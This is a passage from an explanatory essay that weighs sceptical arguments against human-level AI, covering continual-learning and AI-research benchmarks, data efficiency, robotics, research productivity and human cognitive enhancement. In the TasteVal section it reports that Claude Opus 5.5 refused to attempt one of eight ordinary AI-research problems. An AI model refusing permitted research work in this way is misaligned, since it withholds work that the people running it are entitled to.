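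| GPT-5.4 | Automatic retrieval of stored memories | 20.2% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own notes | 7.8% | $14 |
| GPT-5.4 | A "playbook" revised after each question | 8.6% | $63 |

Experience helped, but even the best system captured only about a quarter of the possible improvement. A common failure was forming a wrong belief early and keeping it despite feedback. Keeping the whole history in the context worked at least as well as most of the dedicated memory systems, which is a problem for long jobs because a year's work will not fit. However, a gain of 100% is a theoretical maximum that a person would not reach either, so 25% may be closer to human performance than it looks.

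*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, is closer to office work. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, and each task has five levels that build on one another. To pass a level, a system must meet every requirement, of which there are about 27 on average, and failing a level ends the task. With one chance to correct each failed submission, the best system, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks.

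The second figure is less bad than it sounds. A worker with a 75% chance of passing each level would finish all five only about 24% of the time, even if the worker did no worse on later levels. The scores also don't isolate learning, because the researchers did not test the system with its memory erased between tasks. The same six models averaged 28% with one agent program and 17% with another, so some of the weakness lies in software that engineers can replace without changing the model. The researchers did not test GPT-6 Astra.

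The problem of forgetting may also be shrinking. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that language models go through several training stages with different material, which would not work if each stage wiped out the one before. Larger models forget less, partly because learning one task disturbs the others less. The essay considers cumulative learning the main remaining weakness. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may then understand the old ones better, but models do this less reliably. Researchers are trying to train models on their own notes and past contexts to make temporary knowledge permanent, but it is unclear whether this will be enough.

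The usual way of building language models therefore seems to leave a gap in continual learning. Other methods need not have this gap, since brains learn continually, and Sutton and Javed, who press the criticism hardest, have founded a company to build machines that do the same. The gap may also be partly a choice. Chan, in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, notes that many techniques for evaluating and aligning AI assume a model that does not change, which gives companies a reason to keep weights frozen even if they could safely update them.

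An employer could test how much the gap matters by giving the same job to a new recruit, an AI system that keeps its memory, and a copy whose memory is erased every night. If the recruit had improved a lot after six months and the two AI systems still performed alike, the substitutes would have failed.

### How much data a person needs

Children learn language from far less material than language models do. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. That is roughly 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many as a child encounters.

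Games show a smaller but still enormous difference. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a post from November 2025, considers AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. For comparison, the post uses a deliberately high estimate of human practice: a professional who has played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35. That comes to about 23 years of nonstop play, so AlphaStar needed over 2,500 times as much practice.

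The author concludes that a system that needs thousands of times more data than a person could never learn skills that leave few records, such as psychotherapy, where sessions are private. The author also concludes that a slow learner can't keep up when circumstances change. Some top players suspected that AlphaStar stopped climbing the rankings because its opponents met it repeatedly and worked out how to beat it. The author's claim that language models had never produced a correct new idea is now out of date, because AI systems have since solved open mathematical problems.

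Defenders of current methods reply that a child is born with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so pretraining, a model's first and largest stage of training, should be compared with evolution rather than childhood. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has described pretraining as a crude kind of evolution.

The comparison is only partly right. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or less than 800 megabytes. Llama 3's training text would fill about 60 terabytes, so children can't inherit anything like that much content, and none are born knowing English. They could inherit a very good way of learning. That would explain why they need so little data, but it would also mean that their brains have a learning procedure that developers have yet to match.

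However, raw word counts may exaggerate the difference. In the first round of the BabyLM competition, in 2023, the winning entries were trained on no more than 100 million words but scored higher on the competition's language tests than models trained on trillions. Models probably use most of the extra text to learn things no child knows, such as organic chemistry and case law.

A model's learning should be judged by how much data it needs to pick up a new skill after pretraining, just as an employer who hires an adult does not count the data that person took in as a child. AlphaStar is a poor guide because it had no general knowledge to draw on. Astra had such knowledge, and it learned ARC-AGI-3's games in about half as many actions as a typical person. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI always learns slowly, though simple grid games may be closer to what a model already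 knows than psychotherapy is.

Children show that a physical system can learn language from 100 million words, so language models' need for trillions is a weakness of the method used to train them. This weakness matters most where data are scarce. A good test would give a model and a group of adult trainees the same few weeks of instruction in a trade that has no written manual. If the best models repeatedly needed hundreds of times more examples than the trainees, more pretraining on text would be unlikely to help.

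### Moravec's paradox

Data on movement are especially scarce. The internet holds trillions of words but few records of the forces that hands apply to objects. Sutton similarly argues that nobody can teach a child to say "Paris" by supplying the right muscle movements, so the child has to find them by trial and error.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts but lacked a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He attributed this paradox to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined the brain circuits involved so thoroughly that people use them without effort. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and people find it hard because they are poorly adapted to it, not because it needs much computation.

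This explanation of why people misjudge difficulty is plausible, but it only roughly predicts what machines will learn first. Sight is far older than speech, yet neural networks could classify photographs about ten years before they could hold a fluent conversation. The explanation also does not imply that physical skill will stay out of reach. If anything, evolution's long search suggests that engineers will need more computation or data.

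### Driverless cars

Machines have advanced further in driving than in any other everyday physical skill. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reports that on 1 September Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, was running a commercial service in 13 American metropolitan areas. Waymo does not publish exact fleet sizes, but Bloomberg's city-by-city estimates add up to more than 3,600 cars, including over 1,200 in San Francisco and over 900 in Los Angeles.

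Waymo's safety record is good. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over the study's roughly 50 million miles, that is about 64 crashes, compared with about 200 for human drivers. Waymo's own figures for serious crashes are even better. But not every robotaxi is driverless yet. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Have 16 Times Fewer Serious Crashes Than You* (2026) reports that the first ones in Munich will not drive themselves. Waymo's results also vary by city, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception.

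Waymo's cars still don't drive as people do. The company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that cars need several kinds of sensor, not just cameras, whereas people manage with their eyes. A licensed driver can also drive in a city they have never visited, while Waymo opens its service one area at a time. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has often said that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Nobody has taught a car to drive in anything like that time, though Waymo's 200 million miles are not a fair comparison because its cars could already drive when they covered most of them.

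Many companies expected driverless taxis to be common by about 2020. The taxis arrived late and still operate in only a small part of the world, so the missed dates reflected a lag rather than a barrier.

### Household robots and world models

Housework is harder than driving in one respect, because a robot in a kitchen has to handle wet plates, soft fruit and drawers that stick, whereas a car mostly has to avoid touching anything. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest with 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation, the winning program earned 26% of the available credit, including credit for partly finished tasks. Real robots have done better on particular chores they had practised. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that learning from experience had roughly halved its robots' failure rate on some of the hardest tasks it tried. Its robots folded laundry in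 real homes and made espresso. Both results are a year old, and neither measures how well a robot does a chore it wasn't trained for in an unfamiliar home.

In July 2026 LeCun remarked that no robot was as smart as a house cat. A cat can look at an unfamiliar shelf, judge whether it can jump that far, and then land there without knocking anything over. LeCun thinks that to do the same, machines will need a world model, an internal model that predicts the results of their actions. A machine would use it to compare several possible actions and choose the best. He wants the model to predict in abstract terms, such as whether a cup will fall, because the exact path of every splash is unpredictable and irrelevant.

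Sutton also wants agents that learn a model of the world and plan with it. He told Sequoia Capital that he could think of no existing system that does this, but allowed that there might be one. The game-playing program MuZero is a counterexample, since it learned its own model of each game and used it to plan. Javed makes the narrower claim that no system plans with abstractions it has discovered for itself, which is harder to refute. People plan this way when they think of a trip in terms of flights rather than footsteps.

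A mathematical result supports the case for world models but weakens it as a criticism of language models. *General agents need world models* (Richens et al., 2025) shows how to recover a world model from an agent's behaviour and goals. The result is that any agent good enough at a wide range of tasks with many steps must already have learned such a model, whether or not its designers put one in. Language models that become capable enough at such tasks will therefore have world models too. For this criticism to hold, LeCun would have to show that training on text can't make them that capable in the physical world. The clumsiness of today's robots doesn't show this, because developers have so little movement data to train them with.

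Human level here means matching people across nearly all cognitive tasks, which excludes manual work, so a machine could reach it without being able to load a dishwasher. Poor physical understanding would matter more, because cognitive work such as engineering or planning surgery relies on it. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) offers one way to measure progress. An agent completes two related basic tasks before it attempts a harder one, and researchers compare its success rate with that of an agent that had no practice. LeCun's remark would be out of date once a robot could learn chores this way in a stranger's kitchen, with chores its makers had not chosen, about as reliably as a person who was also new to that kitchen.

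## Whether research could slow to a halt

Further research might give machines the abilities they still lack, such as learning on the job. But some sceptics argue that each advance takes more resources than the one before, so research could become too difficult to continue before machines reach human level.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued along these lines in 2011. He was answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence races past human intelligence, around 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks the argument into premises. In shortened form:

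1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
2. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch.
3. None of these is likely by 2045.

Allen supported the third premise mainly with what he called the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system in more depth, they need more specialised knowledge to make further progress, and their theories become more complicated. He also objected that Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", which says that information technology improves exponentially, only describes the past and could stop holding.

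A blog post, *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), quotes Kurzweil's reply to Allen. Kurzweil compared technology to a gas, whose overall behaviour is predictable although each particle moves at random. He said that when one technology reached its limits, as vacuum tubes did, the pressure to find another grew. He also argued that the brain must be simpler than Allen thought. It has about 100 trillion connections, but the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information, so he concluded that most of the wiring must repeat a limited number of patterns.

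The comparison with a gas is weak, because nothing guarantees that a successor to the current technology exists. The size of the genome limits how long the brain's design can be, but not how hard that design is to find. Similarly, a safe's combination may have only six digits, but a burglar may still have to try a million combinations to open it.

Later progress in AI has weakened Allen's argument more than Kurzweil's reply did. Allen thought that advanced software required a prior scientific understanding of human cognition. Developers have since trained models that prove theorems and write programs, without first gaining that understanding. Efforts to understand and copy brains have gone slowly, as he expected, but building AI from scratch has gone much faster. AI Impacts had complained that Allen described the rates of progress only in words, which makes it hard to tell whether progress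 will be too slow to meet a particular date.

### Eighteen times the researchers for the same growth

Economists have measured how quickly research gets harder. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Their best example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This growth rate, about 35% a year, held steady for nearly half a century. But by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If we count the original workforce as 1, the equation went from 1 × 35% to roughly 18 × 1.9%. Research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year, and the growing workforce made up for it.

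Bloom and colleagues found similar declines elsewhere, including about 5% a year for research into crop yields. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity fell 41-fold after the 1930s while research effort rose 23-fold, so growth slowed by less than half.

Growth therefore holds steady if effort rises as fast as productivity falls, and slows if effort rises more slowly. How much it slows depends on why productivity is falling. If productivity fell by 6.8% a year regardless of what researchers did, a workforce of fixed size would produce growth of 35% × e^(−0.068t) after t years. If productivity fell only because earlier researchers had made the easier discoveries, a fixed workforce would use up those discoveries more slowly than a growing one would, and growth would be 35% / (1 + 0.068t). The table applies both formulas to the 43 years from 1971 to 2014.

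| Workforce | Cause of the decline | Growth after 43 years | Rise in chip density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 18-fold | Either | 35% a year | 3 million times |
| Stays the same | Passing time | 2% a year | 120 times |
| Stays the same | Earlier discoveries | 9% a year | 1,000 times |

In the second row, density would never rise above about 160 times its starting level. In the third row, there is no ceiling, and the same workforce would reach the three-million-fold increase after about 260 years. The third row is probably closer to the truth for chips, since Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity may have fallen so fast because effort rose so sharply.

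Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating steady percentage growth as normal. By its count, chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first. Needing 25 times as many people to do that is hardly surprising. Bloom and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, writing that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The objection matters a great deal for human-level intelligence because the target is fixed, so progress can reach it without keeping up a constant percentage rate, as long as it doesn't level off first.

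### Diminishing returns and a fixed target

Toby Walsh, who later predicted that Astra would fail at things an eight-year-old can do, has long doubted that machine intelligence will run away. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, gives six arguments:

1. Speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thought faster still couldn't play chess.
2. Human intelligence is not a special level, so nothing dramatic need happen when machines pass it.
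3. A system that gets better at a task does not thereby get better at improving itself.
4. Each improvement may be smaller than the last.
5. Intelligence may have limits, set by physics or by its own complexity.
6. Even exponential growth in computing power is too slow for some problems.

To illustrate the fourth, Walsh imagines a system in which each improvement is half the size of the last. If the first improvement adds half of the original intelligence, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which never passes 2. But shrinking gains do not always imply a ceiling. If the improvements were ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total would pass 2 at the third improvement and keep rising without limit. A ceiling would prevent human-level intelligence only if it were below human level. Walsh expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years.

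In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad also directs his doubts at runaway growth. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that they will soon become many times more intelligent. He first argues that sustained explosive growth would be extraordinary, so forecasters need extraordinary evidence for it. A model from 1960 projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but population growth slowed instead.

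His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find, which he compares to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first. Over about half a century, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from more than forty to less than one.

A third reason is bottlenecks. If a share p of a process becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process speeds up by

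1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI made nine-tenths of research a hundred times faster, research as a whole would go about nine times faster. The remaining tenth would limit the overall speedup to ten times, however fast the rest became. This bottleneck could prevent an explosion, but it would not bring research to a halt.

Thorstad also argues that performance rises much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, researchers applied exponentially more computing power and got roughly linear gains. Even if a chess program needs ten times as much computing power for each equal gain in its rating, it will eventually pass the human champion if it keeps improving, as Deep Blue did, because the champion's rating hardly changes. But research could fall short of human-level intelligence if computing power, or another resource needed for each gain, runs out first.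 Whether that happens depends partly on physical constraints, which are Thorstad's remaining reason.

### Chips, electricity, money and data

Transistors can't shrink much further. According to Thorstad, the best chips are hard to cool and have transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Many forecasters think Moore's law will end in the 2020s, and most of the others think it already has. But AI companies can still use more chips, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs.

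More chips need more electricity. If each of those 100,000 GPUs drew two kilowatts, including cooling, they would use 0.2 gigawatts in total. The world generates roughly 3,500 gigawatts on average. If the largest training cluster doubled its consumption every year, it would need all of that in about 14 years. Money sets a similar limit. If a training run cost $1 billion and that cost tripled every year, the cost would exceed the world's annual economic output after 11 years.

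These examples are illustrations, not forecasts, and more efficient chips would push both dates back. But they show that growth at such rates can last only about a decade. There is still room to grow before then, since a cluster that used 1% of the world's electricity would be about 175 times as large as the one in the example. Nobody knows whether that is enough to reach human-level machine intelligence, though developers evidently don't need the far greater computation that rerunning evolution would take.

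Better methods also let the same hardware do more. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that algorithmic efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, a company that bought no more chips could do 700 times as much with its existing ones after seven years. Progress would probably slow if the hardware stopped growing, because researchers also use chips for experiments, but it would not stop immediately.

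Data are a different kind of constraint, because no company can buy ten times as much human writing as now exists. Developers can select existing text more carefully, or train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The second method suits mathematics and programming, but it does little for skills whose results a computer cannot check. Where such skills also leave few records, a shortage of data could hold them back long after other abilities had reached human level.

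### AI as the extra researchers

The chip industry kept its growth steady by hiring, but no industry can keep multiplying its workforce by 18. Machines could take over the research when there are no more people to hire. Thorstad objects that ideas run out because of the problem itself, no matter who is working on it. That is true, but in Bloom and colleagues' equation a growing supply of researchers can offset the decline, and AI developers can make as many copies of a good model as their hardware can run. The copies would be of little use if they couldn't choose worthwhile experiments, since they would only compete for the same chips.

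Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested that ability. They gave AI models and human experts eight research problems of the kind that AI companies work on, such as training language models and making them resist malicious prompts. An attempt goes like this:

1. The model or expert, called the Researcher, reads the problem and describes an experiment in words.
2. A separate AI agent, the Coder, writes the code and runs it on a single GPU. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8.
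3. The Researcher reads the results and designs the next experiment.
4. The attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours in all.

In one published but unused sample problem, the Researcher has to pick 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu, yet both languages count equally in the score. The Researcher must decide which pages to keep and how often to repeat the Zulu ones.

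Jaffe and Sherburn measure skill by how little GPU time a Researcher needs. If the best expert needs 20 hours of GPU time to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The experts were well qualified. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and each was paid to read up on the field for between 4 and 16 hours beforehand. However, there were only three experts per problem on average (24 for eight problems), so the standard on each problem was the best result from a very small group. The 2.3 is also an average over seven problems, because Opus 5.5 refused to attempt the eighth, and a model's results often varied enormously between problems.

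The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Doubling every three months means a 16-fold increase in a year, nearly as much as the number of researchers in the chip industry grew over 43 years. But the models' final scores, regardless of GPU time, doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating. The speed at which models reach an expert's result has therefore improved much faster than their ability to exceed it.

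These results undermine Walsh's argument about self-improvement, at least in its original form. In 2016 he could point out that deep learning had not improved itself and that people had devised every better algorithm, but models now design useful experiments on how to train models.

Cunningham and colleagues call growth self-sustaining if it speeds up as the technology improves, with all other inputs fixed. In their basic model, this requires a 1% improvement in AI methods to raise the flow of new improvements by more than 1%. Historical estimates fall short of this unless AI contributes to the research. Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend into a fuller version of the model. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, the condition would hold across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If people still received a third of the money,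 it would hold in the upper half of that range at best. Failing the condition would rule out self-sustaining growth, but progress could continue as it has so far, with more chips and more researchers every year.

### What a fixed coding agent leaves unmeasured

TasteVal uses the same Coder throughout, so a model gets no credit for writing better code. The fixed Coder may also handicap the experts, who might notice something by working in the code themselves. Jaffe and Sherburn let one model, Opus 4.8, do both jobs, and its multiplier hardly changed (0.80 instead of 0.84). They did not run the same check on people.

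The problems are also tidier than real research, since each has a fast, reliable score and runs on one GPU, while companies run experiments on thousands of GPUs. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 seldom repeated a run.

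Originality is harder to assess. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the literature among 540 final submissions by models, but they found none in the experts' submissions either. Forty hours on one GPU may be too little time and computing power for anyone to invent something.

TasteVal's largest omission is choosing what to work on, since it supplies the problem. Other tests suggest that models are weaker at this. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. However, the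 test counts even a brilliant proposal as a miss if nobody pursued it. Good judgement about problems is also hard to score. When Anthropic built a test from experienced researchers' preferences between AI safety proposals, it estimated that other researchers would agree with the answers only 77% of the time.

If models stay weak at choosing problems, people can keep choosing for them, as Alpöge did with the Riemann hypothesis. Human judgement would then be a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes, which limits the speed of research but doesn't stop it.

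### Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vernor Vinge (2007) still thought superhuman intelligence was the most likely future, barring a catastrophe, but he also described how research might halt. In this alternative, the "Age of Failed Dreams", nobody ever works out how to write the software. He listed symptoms that can be compared with what has happened since.

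| Symptom | Record up to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Creating software remains a job for software engineers | Partly present: AI writes a great deal of code, but engineers direct large projects |
| Projects to exploit powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly | Absent: the largest training runs have produced the most capable models |
| Some failures are so deep that people have to walk away | Ordinary software projects still fail, but AI companies have enlarged theirs |
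| Large projects in total automation fail spectacularly | Mostly absent: driverless taxis came late but crash less often than human drivers |
| Demand for better hardware falls, and Moore's law fails with no physical barrier in sight | Reversed: demand is very high, and the barriers are physical and financial |
| Materials research stagnates, partly for lack of new computers | The cause is absent, because new computers keep arriving |
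| Simple hardware such as data storage is the last to stagnate | Does not arise, since other hardware has not stagnated |
| Huge databases exist without software that can exploit them | Absent: developers trained language models on huge collections of text |
| Human-level AI never arrives, nor do machines that assemble objects from molecules | The assemblers have not arrived, and people dispute whether the AI has |

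The symptoms about software matter most, because in Vinge's scenario they cause the others. Software fails, so customers stop wanting faster computers, and manufacturers stop improving them. Two large rewrites from 2026 are evidence against this scenario. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, published in July, Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Moving its roughly 535,000 lines of code took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, which Engineer's Codex published in November, one engineer did most of this with support from a team. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year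 or two.

A rewrite is easier than a new program of the same size, because the old version defines exactly what the new one should do and engineers can compare the two. These cases therefore don't show that AI can design a large system from scratch, but they do show that one of the slowest and riskiest jobs in software engineering has become much easier, which is the opposite of what Vinge's scenario requires.

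Vinge imagined disappointed enthusiasts in old people's homes in 2040, still asking where the singularity was, so there is still time for the symptoms of a halt to appear. The first would probably be a training run much larger than Astra's that produced no better a model, followed by companies cancelling their orders for chips.

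## Raising human intelligence with drugs, training or genes

Even if research on machine intelligence stalled, people might become more intelligent by changing their own brains. But natural selection has been shaping human brains for so long that some sceptics think no easy improvements remain.

### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turned this argument into a test for proposed enhancements. If a change would improve people, they ask, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They call the question the evolutionary optimality challenge. The reasoning behind it has two premises:

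1. A simple change that made people more intelligent, without a serious cost, would have helped their ancestors survive and reproduce.
2. Natural selection spreads simple changes that help with survival and reproduction.

If both are true, people should already have every such change, and a drug or gene that seems to provide another probably has a hidden drawback.

The informal version is called Algernon's law, after a laboratory mouse in a Daniel Keyes story. The mouse becomes brilliant after an operation and then declines. The essayist Gwern calls it the Algernon Argument. An early web page, *Algernon's Law*, describes it as a "neurohacker's tool, not a physical law" and says it has exceptions. In *What is Algernon's Law?*, mariven objects that people's surroundings have changed too fast for natural selection to keep up.

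Bostrom and Sandberg develop that objection into "changed trade-offs", the first of three possible answers to the challenge. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, and 60% in newborns. A brain that burned more energy could have been fatal to ancestors who often went hungry, but most people in rich countries could eat a little more. The mother's pelvis also limited the size of a baby's head, but surgeons can now deliver a baby by caesarean section. A treatment that slightly prolonged brain growth in infancy might therefore be safe now, although it would once have been dangerous. The demands on the brain have changed too. Reading for hours takes a kind of concentration that would once have left people vulnerable to predators, and writing has existed for only a few thousand years.

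Another answer is that natural selection favours the traits that leave the most surviving descendants, which aren't always the traits people want. For example, no one has evolved a voluntary off-switch for fertility, though many people want one and use contraceptives instead. Similarly, mathematical talent may matter far more to a modern person than it ever mattered to the number of children their ancestors raised. Bostrom and Sandberg compare someone trying to enhance humans to a mediocre technician who could never design a car but could adapt a BMW to a purpose it wasn't designed for, such as collecting rain.

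The remaining answer is that evolution works under restrictions. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) divides these into fundamental inability, local optima and lags. An example of fundamental inability is that no animal could grow a silicon chip, however useful. The appendix may be an example of a local optimum. People might be better off without one, but a smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so selection works against the intermediate steps. Lags arise because selection is slow. By the paper's calculation, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to 50%. At 25 years per generation, that is 230,000 years, most of the time our species has existed.

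A change that would be useful today may not have helped our ancestors, because the trade-offs have changed and because what people value differs from what selection favored. Even if it would have helped them, evolutionary restrictions may have kept selection from spreading it. The challenge is therefore useful for sorting proposals, but it doesn't show that all of them will fail. For example, Bostrom and colleagues are wary of stimulants that let people sleep less, because sleep does more than save energy and scientists don't fully understand what else it does.

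The challenge is also weaker against modest improvements than against extreme ones. Intelligence tests have an average score of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 points, so about one person in 44 scores above 130. High intelligence doesn't generally harm these people's health. Raising more people to their level wouldn't require a new kind of brain, but going far beyond the most intelligent people who have ever lived might require one, and would be more likely to have hidden drawbacks.

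### Stimulants in healthy adults

Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (Ritalin) and amphetamine for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and modafinil for narcolepsy. Many healthy students and office workers take these drugs because they believe they will think better. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, combined 47 studies that compared the drugs with a placebo in healthy adults who were not short of sleep. They measured each effect as

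(average score with the drug − average score with the placebo) / standard deviation of the scores

| Drug | Studies | Overall effect | Largest reported benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | 0.28, on updating memory |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | 0.43, on recall |
| d-amphetamine | 10 | None found | None found |

An effect of 0.21 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, and an effect of 0.12 would move them to about the 55th. An earlier analysis, *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (2015), also found small benefits across 48 studies with 1,409 participants. It pooled methylphenidate with amphetamine, so methylphenidate may have produced most of the improvement.

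The tests in these studies are shorter and simpler than much real work. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a harder task, the knapsack problem, in which a person chooses the most valuable set of items that fits within a bag's weight limit. Suppose the bag holds 10 kilograms. Item A weighs 6 kilograms and is worth £90, while B and C weigh 5 kilograms each and are worth £70 each. A has the highest value per kilogram, but it leaves no room for B or C, which together are worth £140. With more items, finding the best combination takes systematic searching.

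Forty people tried eight such puzzles, twice each, in four sessions at least a week apart. They took a placebo in one session and a different one of the three drugs in each of the others, without knowing which they were taking. They solved about half the puzzles, and the drugs did not significantly change that share. But on the drugs they worked longer, moved items in and out of the bag more often, and ended up with slightly less valuable bags. The value they gained per move fell by as much as if the puzzles had been 1.5 levels harder on a scale from 0 to 4.

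People who made better moves than average on the placebo tended to make worse moves than average on methylphenidate, and those who did worse on the placebo tended to do better on the drug. Random variation between sessions would shrink the differences between people but would not by itself reverse them. *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a similar pattern in research on attention, where stimulants often help only people who start with lower ability, and they can make others worse. This is roughly what we would expect from the evolutionary challenge if most people's attention is already near a good balance between focus and alertness.

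Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, measured exam performance, which is closer to what students want from the drug. They gave 75 students 35 minutes to study four short texts and examined them the next day. Some students took methylphenidate before studying, some took it before the exam, and some took only placebos. The placebo group averaged 37.8 points out of 72, compared with 39.4 for those who took the drug before studying and 40.9 for those who took it before the exam.

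None of these differences was statistically significant, and the researchers' Bayesian analysis favoured no effect. But the 3.1-point gap between the placebo group and the group that took the drug before the exam is about 0.36 standard deviations, larger than the overall effect Roberts and colleagues found. With about 25 students per group, the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, so the data don't fully support the paper's title.

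Existing stimulants evidently produce small gains on some tests but have not been shown to improve performance on harder work. These results are weak evidence about what a drug designed to raise intelligence could do, because the stimulants' makers were trying to treat sleepiness and poor attention.

### Brain training and brain stimulation

Training might seem safer than a drug, since it uses the brain's own ability to learn. In a common exercise called 2-back, a player watches a series of letters and responds whenever the current letter matches the one two places earlier. People who practise this get better at it and also at 3-back. Psychologists call this improvement on a similar task near transfer. Raising general intelligence would require far transfer, which is improvement on tasks that have little in common with the exercise, such as an IQ test.

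*Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) summarises an analysis of 332 samples and 21,968 participants. The programmes included memory exercises, video games, music lessons, chess and exercise games. The average effect on far transfer, meaning improvement in skills unlike those trained, initially appeared to be 0.12 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1.8 IQ points. But many of the studies compared trained people with people who did nothing, and those who train may expect to improve and try harder on the final test. When the researchers counted only studies in which the comparison group also did some activity, and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average effect was 0.00.

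Defenders of brain training reply that the programmes differ, so some may work even if the average effect is zero. Gobet and Sala tested this and found that chance was enough to explain the differences between the types of programme in the training data. Results vary by chance even when every study measures the same thing. In a simulation they describe, 30 studies of a single true correlation of 0.33 produced estimates from −0.10 to 0.56. The evidence is least certain for chess, where only three samples had an active comparison group. Near transfer remained after the same corrections, so the exercises do teach skills, but only for particular kinds of task.

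Other researchers have tried to make training more effective with transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), a weak electric current applied through the scalp. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines 23 trials in healthy adults. All participants trained, but some received real stimulation while the rest wore electrodes with no stimulation. Real stimulation improved working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information briefly, by 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.32).

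The improvement was statistically significant on the tasks people had practised, but smaller and not significant on other working-memory tasks. The two results did not differ significantly, so it is unclear whether the benefit transfers to unpractised tasks. The trials did not measure general intelligence. Even if the full improvement of 0.19 standard deviations carried over to an IQ test, it would raise scores by less than three points.

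### What school does to IQ

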